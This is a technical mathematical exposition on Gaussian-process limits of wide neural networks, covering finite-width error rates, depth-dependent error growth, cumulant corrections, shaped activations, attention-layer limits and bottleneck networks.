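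The pooling kernel can still be correct for such a network. If no later layer reuses the matrix, its products with $o^1$ and $o^2$ are jointly Gaussian given those vectors. Their covariance depends only on inner products, which converge, and computing it requires no inverse. The difficulty in the proof arises when a program reuses the matrix on vectors that depend on the earlier products.

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* proves its error bound for a restricted version of the extended language, in which scalars come only from inner products divided by $n$ and from functions of other scalars. A function with scalar parameters must satisfy a weakened Lipschitz condition, which lets its slope in the vector entries grow in proportion to the size of the scalars, and its slope in the scalars grow in proportion to the size of the vector entries. An ordinary Lipschitz condition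 would exclude attention, whose output multiplies scalars by vectors. Layer normalisation qualifies if the network adds a small positive constant to the variance before taking the square root, as practical implementations do.

If a vector is a linear combination of earlier ones, the proof for programs without scalars replaces its matrix product with the same combination of the earlier products. With scalars, this replacement may be wrong at finite width, so the paper assumes that the limiting Gaussian variables have a nonsingular covariance matrix. This is stricter than Yang's rank stability, which allows linear relations that hold exactly at every width. For example, a sentence that contains the word "the" twice gives two identical query vectors if the network has no information about word positions. Rank stability allows this, but the nonsingularity assumption excludes it unless the program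 computes the repeated vector only once.

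## The error at finite width and its growth with depth

The covariance rules are exact only at infinite width. For shallow networks of ordinary width, the error is small and shrinks at a known rate as width grows. In ReLU networks, the error builds up from layer to layer and becomes large once the depth is comparable to the width.

### Simulated networks

Yang tested the predicted kernels on four kinds of finite network: a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer, and a fully connected network with batch normalisation and ReLU. The inputs were the two sentences about the fox for the first three, and 64 photographs from CIFAR-10 in two batches of 32 for the last. Yang drew 100 random networks of each kind at every power-of-two width from 32 to 8192 and measured the relative distance between the kernel of their outputs and the infinite-width kernel. The distance fell like $1/\sqrt n$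 with the width $n$, so going from 32 neurons to 8192 divides the error by 16.

To test the whole distribution of the outputs, Yang also sampled 100,000 recurrent networks with 1000 neurons each and plotted the final output for one sentence against the final output for the other. The histogram matched the contour lines of the predicted Gaussian. In a separate sample of 100 such networks, the entries of the empirical covariance typically varied from network to network by at most a tenth of their predicted values.

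The recurrent networks in these tests took at most nine steps, which is very few compared with 1000 neurons, so the tests show how the error depends on width but not on depth.

### How fast the error shrinks

Theorems about the rate of convergence usually measure the error with a Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance between draws from one and their partners from the other, over all ways of pairing them.

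*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* compares the vectors of a finite program with those of an idealised copy, in which each layer consists of $n$ independent neurons that follow the limiting distribution exactly. With each vector divided by the square root of its length, the distance between the two is at most

$$c \sum_{m} \frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where the sum runs over the hidden widths $m$ and the constant $c$ does not depend on them. A single layer of 100 neurons contributes as much to this sum as ten layers of 10,000.

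The proof pairs the two copies line by line. At each matrix product, both copies are Gaussian given the earlier lines, and the proof uses the same Gaussian noise for both, so they differ only in their conditional means and variances. These depend on inner products of earlier vectors, which are close to their limits because they are averages over neurons. The new vectors are therefore close too.

For whole layers, the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is tight. In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, the average squared activation in the fourth hidden layer has a relative standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{5/n}$ in the idealised copy. The real network's value is larger because the three layers below add fluctuations of their own, and no pairing of the two networks can remove this difference.

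The distribution of a few outputs converges faster. Let $S$ be the variance of one output given the hidden layers, let $\bar s$ be the mean of $S$, and let $p_s$ be the Gaussian density with variance $s$. The density of the output at a point $x$ is the average of $p_S(x)$ over random networks. Expanding around $\bar s$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,p_S(x) \approx p_{\bar s}(x) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(S)\,\frac{\partial^2 p_s(x)}{\partial s^2}\Big|_{s=\bar s}.$$

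$S - \bar s$ has mean zero, so the first-order term vanishes and the error is of order $1/n$, even though the fluctuations of $S$ are of order $1/\sqrt n$. Trevisan proved this rate for fully connected networks of any depth, and Favaro and colleagues proved it for a single output on a single input. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, credit Celli and Peccati with proving it for any fixed number of outputs and showing that no faster rate is possible.

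The faster rate requires a nonsingular limiting covariance matrix. In the attention layer with independent queries and keys, this matrix is singular because the limiting outputs at two positions are equal with probability 1. At finite width the two outputs differ by order $1/\sqrt n$, and averaging over networks cannot cancel this difference because the limit allows no difference at all.

*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* also includes simulations of the output distribution. For each width, they compare the outputs of 5000 random networks with the limiting distribution and fit a power of $n$ to the distance:

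| Architecture | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −0.72 |
| Fully connected, depth 4 | −0.92 |
| Residual | −0.80 |
| Recurrent, five steps | −0.58 |

We cannot tell from these exponents whether the rate is $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt n$. With 5000 samples, the sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt{5000} \approx 0.014$, which exceeds $1/n$ once the width passes about 70. The paper's explanation is that the slope flattens towards −1/2 beyond that width. However, the number of samples is the same at every width, so the sampling error is too, and the slope should flatten towards zero. A true exponent of −1 plus a constant sampling error would give fitted values like these, but a slower true rate might as well.

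### The constants and the number of inputs

For one hidden layer, the constant in the slower bound is explicit. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) adapts a theorem of Basteri and Trevisan in which the constant is the typical size of one neuron's fluctuation around the kernel matrix, divided by the square root of that matrix's smallest positive eigenvalue. For a single input to a ReLU network with output variance 1, the constant is $\sqrt 5$, so the bound at width $n$ is $\sqrt{5/n}$, which is 0.071 for $n = 1000$. The actual distance, estimated from the fourth cumulant of the output, is about $1.5/n$, or 0.0015, so the bound is nearly 50 times the estimate.

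The constant also grows with the number of inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues show that for polynomial activation functions it grows at most like the square root of that number. With 1000 inputs, such a bound is of little use for a network of width 1000, and the width has to grow at least as fast as the dataset for the bound to stay useful. The growth disappears if one measures the average error per input instead of the total.

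This allows a statement about the whole random function, not just its values at finitely many inputs. For one hidden layer, a polynomial activation function and any closed and bounded set of inputs, Wiederhold and colleagues prove that the largest error over the set is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Favaro and colleagues prove a bound for any depth and smooth activation functions, but with a rate of $n^{-1/8}$. If the constant were 1, a network would need 100 million neurons per layer to bring that bound down to 0.1.

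### How each layer passes on its error

A ReLU network with one input, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases allows an exact calculation at any width. Let $Q_l = 2\hat C^l(x,x)$, where $\hat C^l$ is the empirical covariance of hidden layer $l$. Given the layers up to $l$, this is the variance of the pre-activations in layer $l+1$, so each of those pre-activations is $\sqrt{Q_l}\,g_j$ with $g_j$ an independent standard Gaussian. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so the next empirical covariance is

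$$Q_{l+1} = Q_l \cdot A_{l+1}, \qquad A_{l+1} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n 2\,\phi(g_j)^2 .$$

The factor $A_{l+1}$ does not depend on the lower layers. Its mean is 1, since ReLU halves the average square. Each term has mean square $4 \times 3/2 = 6$ and therefore variance 5, so $A_{l+1}$ has variance $5/n$. After $l$ hidden layers, $Q_l$ is the first-layer variance times a product of $l$ independent factors, and its mean equals the infinite-width value exactly. The mean square of each factor is $1 + 5/n$, so the variance of $Q_l$, divided by its squared mean, is

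$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^l - 1 .$$

In a linear network, where $\phi$ is the identity and $\sigma_w^2 = 1$, each term is $g_j^2$, which has variance 2, so 2 replaces 5.

For small $l/n$ the formula is close to $5l/n$, as if the layers' errors simply added up. For larger $l/n$ it grows exponentially:

| Width | Hidden layers | Relative variance | $5l/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
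| 256 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 32 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 5 |

The covariance is typically off by 28% in the first network and by 93% in the second. For the networks in the last row, the infinite-width covariance is correct on average but wrong for nearly every draw.

If the layers have different widths, the formula becomes a product with one factor $1 + 5/n_l$ per layer, so one narrow layer can account for most of the relative variance. Ten hidden layers of 1000 neurons give a relative variance of 0.05. Narrowing one of them to 50 neurons raises it to 0.15.

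The formula also shows how large the unspecified constant $c$ in the bound for tensor programs can be. This constant depends on the program and therefore on its depth, but the theorem gives no formula for this dependence. The bound holds for every $p \ge 1$, where the error is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance between paired draws. For a ReLU network with 40 hidden layers and first-layer variance 1, the same $c$ must work at every width, including a width of 5, where $\mathbb{E}[Q_{40}^2] = 2^{40}$. With $p = 4$, the relevant quantity is the fourth root of $2^{40}$, which is 1024, while the corresponding value for the idealised copy is about 1.2, so the bound can hold only if $c$ is at least 57. At width 1000, the bound with $c = 57$ permits an error of 72 in a vector whose typical length is about 1, whereas the actual fluctuation of $Q_{40}$ is 47%.

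Not every network accumulates error in this way. Near a fixed point $q^*$ of the variance recursion, a small error in the variance at one layer reaches the next multiplied by the slope $s$ of the recursion at $q^*$. If each layer adds a fresh error of variance $v/n$, the total after many layers is

$$\frac vn\,(1 + s^2 + s^4 + \cdots) = \frac{v}{n(1-s^2)} .$$

ReLU with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ has slope 1, because its recursion leaves every variance unchanged. The variance of the error therefore keeps growing with depth. For the error-function network with $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$, the slope is 0.45, and the variance of the error levels off at 25% above what a single layer adds.

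Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by a random factor with mean $\chi_1$ and variance of order $1/n$. The mean is 1 on the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases, so for a smooth activation function the fluctuations in this distance grow with depth, much as those of $Q_l$ do in a ReLU network.

### The fourth cumulant and the 1/n expansion

The random variance of a layer also makes the next layer non-Gaussian. Given the layers below, a pre-activation $h$ is Gaussian with variance $Q$, so $\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3\,\mathbb{E}[Q^2]$. Subtracting the value $3\,\mathbb{E}[Q]^2$ for a Gaussian leaves the fourth cumulant, which is

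$$\kappa_4 = 3\operatorname{Var}(Q).$$

The squares of two different neurons in the same layer have covariance $\operatorname{Var}(Q)$, because both neurons share the same $Q$.

Physicists first turned this into a systematic expansion in powers of $1/n$. Nica and Ortmann recount that Yaida derived a recursion over layers for the fourth cumulant. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended it to several inputs and to training in the book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, without full mathematical rigour. In 2024, Hanin proved that the cumulant of order $2k$ is of order $n^{1-k}$. The fourth cumulant is thus of order $1/n$ and the sixth of order $1/n^2$, so a correction that uses only the fourth can work well.

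At first order, the recursion has the same form as the sum for the variance error. The fourth cumulant at each new layer is the previous layer's cumulant multiplied by $s^2$, plus a new contribution from sampling $n$ neurons. With several inputs, the cumulant is a table of covariances between entries of the empirical covariance matrix instead of a single number, and the multiplication uses Gaussian expectations at that layer.

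Nica and Ortmann turn these cumulants into an explicit probability density. The second derivative in the expansion of $\mathbb{E}\,p_S(x)$ is $\tfrac14$ times the fourth derivative of the Gaussian density in $x$. For a neuron with variance 1, this gives

$$\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[1 + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,\big(x^4 - 6x^2 + 3\big)\right].$$

They call this a para-Gaussian distribution and extend it to any fixed number of neurons and inputs. Its total variation distance from the true distribution, meaning its largest error in the probability of any event, is of order $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ for the Gaussian. The theorem assumes a nonsingular kernel and an activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial and is differentiable almost everywhere.

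Take width 100 and four hidden layers, so that $\kappa_4 = 0.65$. A Gaussian puts a probability of 0.0027 on values more than three standard deviations from zero, and the para-Gaussian density puts 0.0070 there. For two neurons in the same layer, the corrected joint density is the product of the separate densities times

$$1 + \tfrac14\operatorname{Var}(Q)\,(x^2-1)(y^2-1).$$

At width 64 with four hidden layers, the two neurons are therefore 1.8 times as likely to both be near two standard deviations as they would be if they were independent.

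The corrected density for one neuron turns negative once $\kappa_4$ exceeds 4, because its bracket has a minimum of $1 - \kappa_4/4$, at $x = \pm\sqrt3$. In a ReLU network of width 100 this happens at 18 hidden layers. Even in shallower networks, the correction is less reliable in the tails than in the centre. Nica and Ortmann compared the corrected density for two inputs with about four million simulated linear networks of width 32 and depth 4. The agreement was close in the bulk of the distribution, but in the tails the predicted ratio to the Gaussian density kept rising where the true ratio did not.

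An exact solution for linear networks shows what the first-order recursion misses. Feed two orthogonal inputs of variance 1 into such a network, and compare the squared output of one neuron on the first input with the squared output of another neuron on the second. The recursion gives these squares a covariance of zero at order $1/n$. The exact value is

$$\frac13\left[\Big(1+\frac2n\Big)^l + 2\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^l - 3\right],$$

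which is of order $1/n^2$ when $l$ is fixed but reaches 1.56 at width 32 and depth 32. Adding finitely many further cumulants does not help at such depths, because every order of the expansion then contributes about equally.

With several inputs, the average covariance also shifts by an amount of order $1/n$. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) computes this shift for the network's covariance and for the neural tangent kernel, using diagrams that physicists developed to organise such expansions. At the fourth layer of a network with GELU activations, the corrected kernels matched averages over simulated networks down to a width of about 20. For ReLU and a single input, neither the average tangent kernel nor the average covariance needs a correction.

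The predicted critical point between order and chaos does not quite match experiments, which could be an effect of finite width. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, tested this by expanding in the ratio of depth to width. They found corrections to the depth scale at every order, but the critical point did not appear to move. They advise scepticism about the second result because their expansion is valid only in the ordered phase and breaks down at the critical point.

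### Letting depth grow with width

When $l/n$ is of order one, it is simpler to let depth and width go to infinity together than to add corrections to the infinite-width limit. Let $t = l/n$ play the role of time. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies $Q$ by a factor whose deviation from 1 has variance $5/n$, and one unit of time contains $n$ layers. The total is neither negligible nor infinite, and in the limit $Q$ follows the stochastic differential equation

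$$dQ_t = \sqrt5\;Q_t\,dB_t .$$

$Q_t$ follows the stochastic differential equation $dQ_t=\sqrt5\,Q_t\,dB_t$, where $dB_t$ is a random Gaussian step over a short time $dt$, with variance $dt$. If the first-layer variance is 1, $Q_t$ is log-normal, and $\log Q_t$ has mean $-5t/2$ and variance $5t$.

At $t = 1$ a few very large values keep the mean of $Q$ at 1, but the median is 0.08, and about 87% of networks lie below the infinite-width value. Half of the expected value of $Q^2$ comes from the roughly four networks in a million whose $\log Q$ is more than 4.5 standard deviations above its mean. An estimate of the relative variance from 10,000 simulated networks, each with 100 layers of 100 neurons, would therefore almost certainly fall far below 130.

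*The Neural Covariance SDE*, by Li, Nica and Roy, shows that an ordinary ReLU network has no such stochastic differential equation for two inputs. Each layer changes the correlation between any two inputs by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows, so in the joint limit of depth and width the correlation jumps to 1 immediately.

Li and colleagues describe the finite network by adding two terms to the recursion, a shift of order $1/n$ and random noise of order $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 150 layers of 150 neurons and a starting correlation of 0.3, this version fitted much better than the infinite-width recursion. The infinite-width recursion predicts a gap $1 - \rho$ of about 0.002 at the last layer, but the median gap in the simulated networks was smaller. They give the heuristic explanation that the noise becomes very weak as the correlation approaches 1, so a network whose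 correlation is pushed close to 1 by the noise has little chance of moving away again.

### Shaped activation functions

To keep inputs distinguishable in this limit, one can make the activation function closer to linear as the width $n$ grows. Li and colleagues call this shaping. They give a ReLU-like function the slope $1 + c_+/\sqrt n$ for positive numbers and $1 + c_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones, and rescale the weights so that the variance stays the same on average.

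The power of $n$ follows from the covariance recursion. Such a function is a multiple of $u$ plus $\frac{c_+ - c_-}{2\sqrt n}\,|u|$. The linear part leaves the correlation alone, and $u$ and $|u|$ contribute no cross terms, so only the square of the second coefficient matters. To leading order, one layer changes the correlation by $\nu(\rho)/n$, where

$$\nu(\rho) = \frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} - \rho\arccos\rho\Big).$$

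Over $n$ layers this adds up to a change of order one. If the slopes approached 1 more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the correlation would still jump to 1 unless the two slopes were equal. If they approached 1 faster, the network would behave like a linear one.

With this scaling, the correlation follows

$$d\rho_t = \Big[\nu(\rho_t) - \tfrac12\,\rho_t(1-\rho_t^2)\Big]dt + (1-\rho_t^2)\,dB_t .$$

Only $\nu$ depends on the activation function. The other two terms come from the random weights and are present even in a linear network. Their effect is easier to see in the variable $y = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which runs from $-\infty$ to $\infty$ as $\rho$ runs from $-1$ to 1. For a linear network, the equation becomes

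$$dy_t = \tfrac12\,\rho_t\,dt + dB_t .$$

The noise in $y$ has constant strength, and the drift pushes $y$ away from zero, so a very deep linear network makes any two inputs nearly parallel or nearly opposite. By $t = 1$ the noise has typically moved $y$ by about 1, enough to change a correlation from 0.3 to either 0.86 or −0.60.

Li and colleagues tested the stochastic equation on networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons and a starting correlation of 0.3. The activation function had slope 1 for positive inputs and slope $1 - 1/\sqrt{150} = 0.92$ for negative ones. Taking the width to infinity before the depth leaves only the $\nu$ term, which predicts a final correlation of 0.38 for every network. The simulated correlations had a wide and strongly skewed distribution, which the stochastic equation matched closely.

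Shaping controls the correlation, but the variance remains random. A shaped network is nearly linear, so its $Q$ follows the same kind of equation with $\sqrt2$ in place of $\sqrt5$. The relative variance of $Q$ at $t = 1$ is $e^2 - 1 \approx 6.4$, compared with about 150 for ordinary ReLU in the same limit.

For a smooth activation function with $\phi(0) = 0$ and $\phi'(0) = 1$, Li and colleagues use $s\,\phi(x/s)$ with $s = a\sqrt n$ for a constant $a$, so that typical pre-activations see only the nearly straight part of the curve around zero. The variance $V$ for one input then follows

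$$dV_t = \Big(\tfrac34\phi''(0)^2 + \phi'''(0)\Big)\frac{V_t(V_t-1)}{a^2}\,dt + \sqrt2\,V_t\,dB_t .$$

If the coefficient in brackets is positive, the drift grows like $V^2$ when $V$ is large, and with positive probability $V$ becomes infinite at a finite depth-to-width ratio. If the coefficient is zero or negative, $V$ stays finite at every finite ratio.

For tanh the coefficient is −2, so a deep shaped tanh network is stable. For softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, a smooth version of ReLU, the coefficient depends on which point of the curve one moves to the origin. It is 3/16 at $x = 0$, which gives an unstable network, and −1/36 at $x = \log 2$, which gives a stable one. The sign changes at $x = \log(7/4) \approx 0.56$. Li and colleagues put the change at $\log(5/4)$, which does not follow from the derivatives they give. They therefore classify the point $x = 0.41$ as stable, which other researchers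 had found by numerical optimisation when they trained deep networks without normalisation layers. The coefficient at that point is about 0.04, so the network is unstable according to the formula.

With three or more inputs, one cannot treat each pair separately as in the infinite-width recursion. Write $V(x,x')$ for the random covariance between inputs $x$ and $x'$. Over a short time $dt$, the random changes in $V(x,x')$ and $V(u,u')$ have covariance

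$$\big[V(x,u)\,V(x',u') + V(x,u')\,V(x',u)\big]\,dt .$$

The entries of the covariance matrix therefore fluctuate together, and the outputs are a mixture of Gaussians that no single kernel describes.

The argument requires that each layer's covariance matrix, together with fresh weights, determine the distribution of the next layer's covariance matrix. Residual networks satisfy this, and convolutional networks do with some modification. Recurrent networks do not, because they reuse the same weight matrix.

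## Networks whose covariance stays random as width grows

At fixed depth, the covariance that each layer passes to the next usually converges to a constant as the width grows, and the outputs become Gaussian. The covariance stays random at any width in attention layers with the standard scaling, in networks with one narrow layer, and in networks whose weights have a random or infinite variance. The outputs are then Gaussian given the covariance, so they follow a mixture of Gaussians. Networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width also have limits of this kind, but in the cases below one or two layers are enough.

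### What a random covariance does to the outputs

Let $f$ be the vector of a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and let $S$ be its covariance matrix given the hidden layers. With Gaussian output weights, $f$ is Gaussian given $S$, so for every vector $t$

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\,t\cdot f} = \mathbb{E}\,e^{-\frac12 t^\top S t} \;\ge\; e^{-\frac12 t^\top \mathbb{E}[S]\,t}.$$

The left side, as a function of $t$, determines the distribution of $f$. The right side is the same function for a Gaussian with covariance $\mathbb{E}[S]$, the only Gaussian that could match the distribution of $f$. Because the exponential function is strictly convex, the inequality holds, and the two sides agree for every $t$ only if $S$ is constant with probability 1. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) prove this in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* for one hidden layer and for any model whose last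 layer is a Gaussian process given the layers below it.

Convexity also gives the direction of the departure from a Gaussian. For a single output, the density at zero is the average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi S}$, which is at least the density of a Gaussian with variance $\mathbb{E}[S]$. The fourth cumulant is $3\operatorname{Var}(S)$, as in a layer of finite width, so it is never negative. A mixture therefore has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. Excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, measures the difference:

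$$\text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{3\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\mathbb{E}[S]^2}.$$

For example, if $S$ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the excess kurtosis is 0.75 and the density at zero is 0.445, compared with 0.399 for a standard Gaussian.

### Why standard attention scores stay random

To score a pair of tokens, standard transformers divide the inner product of a query $q^i = W^Q y^i$ and a key $k^j = W^K y^j$ by $\sqrt n$:

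$$s_{ij} = \frac{q^i\cdot k^j}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{\alpha=1}^n q^i_\alpha\,k^j_\alpha .$$

Fix the activations $y^1,\dots,y^T$ of the $T$ tokens. The $n$ terms of the sum are then independent and identically distributed, and each has mean zero because $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are independent. Their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt n$. Dividing it by $n$ gives zero in the limit, which turns attention into average pooling. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead leaves a random number of order 1, and by the central limit theorem the scores become jointly Gaussian with covariance

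$$\mathbb{E}[\mathring s_{ij}\,\mathring s_{i'j'}] = \sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_K^2\;C_{ii'}\,C_{jj'},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the limit of $y^i\cdot y^j/n$, and $\sigma_Q^2/n$ and $\sigma_K^2/n$ are the weight variances. The covariance is a product because the query and the key at a given neuron are independent. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) derives it in a few lines, by averaging over the weights first and the activations afterwards.

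The attention scores stay random as width grows, because a sequence of $T$ tokens has $T^2$ scores at any width and all $n$ output neurons use the same attention weights. Hron and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs therefore do not apply. Arguments based on Gaussian conditioning need the covariance of each output neuron, given the layer's input, to converge to a fixed matrix.

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, give the limit for any fixed number of heads $H$. For head $r$, let $\tilde v^{r,j} = W^{O,r}W^{V,r}y^j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the output matrix. An entry of the layer's output at token $i$ converges in distribution to

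$$Z^{o^i} = \sum_{r=1}^H\sum_{j=1}^T \mathring a^{\,r}_{ij}\;Z^{\tilde v^{r,j}}, \qquad \mathring a^{\,r}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mathring s^{\,r}_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\mathring s^{\,r}_{im}}}.$$

The values $Z^{\tilde v^{r,j}}$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance given by the usual rules, and different heads are independent. The scores are independent of the values. In the limit, the scores are also independent of the individual entries of the queries and keys that produce them, because each neuron contributes only one of the $n$ terms in a score. Given the scores, the output is a linear combination of Gaussians with fixed coefficients.

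Under the modified master theorem, an average over neurons that depends on the scores converges in distribution to a conditional expectation given the scores, which is random. The theorem assumes that the rest of the program does not use the query and key matrices, and that no score uses the same matrix for both its query and its key.

### A two-token example

Take two uncorrelated tokens whose activations have average square 1, one head, and all weight variances equal to $1/n$. The two scores of the first token are independent standard Gaussians. Its attention weight on itself is $a = 1/(1+e^{-D})$, where $D$ is the difference of the two scores and has variance 2. Given the scores, each entry of its output has variance

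$$S = a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

which lies between 1/2 and 1. Numerical integration gives $S$ a mean of 0.637 and a variance of 0.0162, so the excess kurtosis is 0.12. A ReLU layer of width 125 causes the same departure from a Gaussian, but there the departure shrinks as the width grows. With $H$ independent heads, the excess kurtosis is $0.12/H$, or 0.015 for 8 heads.

Outputs can be individually Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. Suppose the query weights are so large that each token puts nearly all its attention on whichever token has the higher score. Each output entry is then a copy of one value, so on its own it is Gaussian with variance 1. The two tokens' selections are independent, so with probability 1/2 they copy the same value and their outputs are equal. Otherwise, their outputs are independent. This mixture of equal and independent outputs is not jointly Gaussian.

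### Simulations, many heads and deep transformers

Sakai and colleagues tested their limit on four uncorrelated tokens, estimating each distribution from 50,000 samples. With two heads, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulated and predicted output distributions fell steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1024. At width 256, the scores divided by $\sqrt n$ were spread out as predicted, while scores divided by $n$ clustered around zero.

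The prediction also matched simulations at width 256 with 1 head and with 256 heads. The test with 256 heads is less demanding, because the predicted distribution is then almost Gaussian. A further test used heads of dimension 64, as in the original transformer, and increased the width and the number of heads together, up to width 1024 with 16 heads. The agreement remained close, although the theorem covers only square weight matrices.

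Hron and colleagues had earlier obtained a Gaussian limit by sending the number of heads to infinity as well. Each head draws its own scores, so the conditional covariance becomes an average over heads and converges. If the output is scaled so that its variance does not grow with the number of heads, the kernel is

$$\Sigma(o^i(x),o^{i'}(x')) = \sum_{j,j'}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathring a_{ij}(x)\,\mathring a_{i'j'}(x')\big]\;\Sigma(v^j(x),v^{j'}(x')).$$

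In the two-token example, the outputs at the two tokens have variance 0.637 and covariance 0.5, so their correlation is 0.785. If the scores were divided by $n$, the correlation would be 1.

This kernel can also represent more than the kernel for scores divided by $n$, which cannot reproduce a convolution. Suppose each head picks one of $k$ offsets uniformly at random, and every position in the head attends to its neighbour at that offset. Averaging over heads then gives each of the $k$ matching pairs of positions a coefficient of $1/k$, as in a convolution. Hron and colleagues prove that a suitable distribution of scores exists, but standard initialisation does not produce it.

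The expectation in the kernel has no closed form for the softmax function, so Hron and colleagues also studied attention that uses the scores directly as weights. If all weight variances are 1 over the width, the kernel for that version at positions $i$ and $i'$ is $C_{ii'}(x,x')$ times the sum of the squared entries of $C(x,x')$. The layer thus multiplies the whole block of covariances for a pair of inputs by a single number.

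There is still no proof of a limit law for a deep transformer with a fixed number of heads. The induction behind the master theorem needs the inner products $y^i\cdot y^j/n$ to converge to constants, but after the first attention layer they are random even at infinite width. The second layer's scores are therefore Gaussian only given the first layer's scores. A natural guess is that one can draw the first layer's scores, compute the covariances given them, draw the second layer's scores from those covariances, and repeat this for later layers. Sakai and colleagues leave the extension to several layers open.

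Work on deep attention networks has therefore continued to use infinitely many heads. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) takes this limit for graph transformers, using a central limit theorem for the sum over heads. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) lets depth and the number of heads go to infinity while the dimension of each head stays fixed. In practice, the embedding dimension (the network's width between attention layers) grows with the number of heads, and the limit in which both go to infinity together remains an open problem.

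### Narrow layers

Some networks have a layer that stays narrow by design. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Suppose one hidden layer, the bottleneck, keeps $m$ neurons while all the others widen. The layers before the bottleneck and the layers after it each converge to a Gaussian process. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, prove that the whole network converges to a deep Gaussian process, a composition of these processes in which the output of one random function is the input of the next.

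Agrawal and colleagues show that the second part converges uniformly over bounded sets of inputs. They need uniform convergence because the input to the second part is random and changes with the width, so convergence at each fixed input is not enough. Their theorem covers any number of bottlenecks and every continuous activation function that grows at most linearly.

The composition is not Gaussian because the layer after the bottleneck receives the covariance

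$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \phi(h_j(x))\,\phi(h_j(x')),$$

an average over $m$ neurons that no amount of width elsewhere makes constant.

For a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, no biases, a single input and bottleneck pre-activations $g_j$ of variance 1, the next layer's variance is $S = \frac2m\sum_j\phi(g_j)^2$. It has mean 1 and variance $5/m$, as in the earlier calculation for ReLU layers of finite width. The excess kurtosis is therefore $15/m$, which is 15 for one neuron and 7.5 for two. With one neuron, the output is exactly zero in the half of networks where $g_1$ is negative.

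| Bottleneck neurons | Probability that the output is zero | Excess kurtosis | Correlation between the squares of two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0.263 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 1.9 | 0.161 |
| 64 | about 0 | 0.23 | 0.035 |

The last column is for a network with two outputs. The outputs are uncorrelated, but both depend on the same $S$, so their squares have correlation $5/(15+2m)$. Agrawal and colleagues derive the general formula, which allows for biases and different inputs for the two outputs, and check it with a million samples from the limiting process at each bottleneck width from 1 to 10. They also prove that a network with a single bottleneck converges to the ordinary Gaussian process as the bottleneck widens.

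In this ReLU network, wide layers after the bottleneck leave every variance unchanged, so they do not remove the effect. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, these layers push the correlation given the bottleneck towards 1, so the output at $x'$ approaches the output at $x$ multiplied by $\sqrt{S(x')/S(x)}$, when $S(x)$ is not zero. This factor is random, and its distribution depends on the angle between the inputs. Even a very deep network therefore keeps some information about that angle, which a network without a bottleneck would lose. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this also holds with biases if $\sigma_w^2 > 2$. In a tanh network, every variance converges to the same fixed point, so the factor tends to 1 and the effect disappears with depth.

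A random covariance also lets a model adapt its kernel to the data during Bayesian inference, because the data make some covariances more probable than others. This is impossible when the covariance is constant. Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate the difference with a noisy step function. A deep Gaussian process with one neuron in its middle layer fits the jump well. As the middle layer widens, the model converges to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, and this limit fits the jump poorly.

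They also compared Bayesian neural networks of different widths on six regression datasets with at most 1000 training examples. Predictions were usually best at 8 to 16 hidden neurons. Beyond that, they got worse and approached those of the limiting Gaussian process. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments on three small datasets, the networks that assigned the highest probability to the data had bottlenecks of 8, 64 and 1024 neurons.

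### Random scales and heavy-tailed weights

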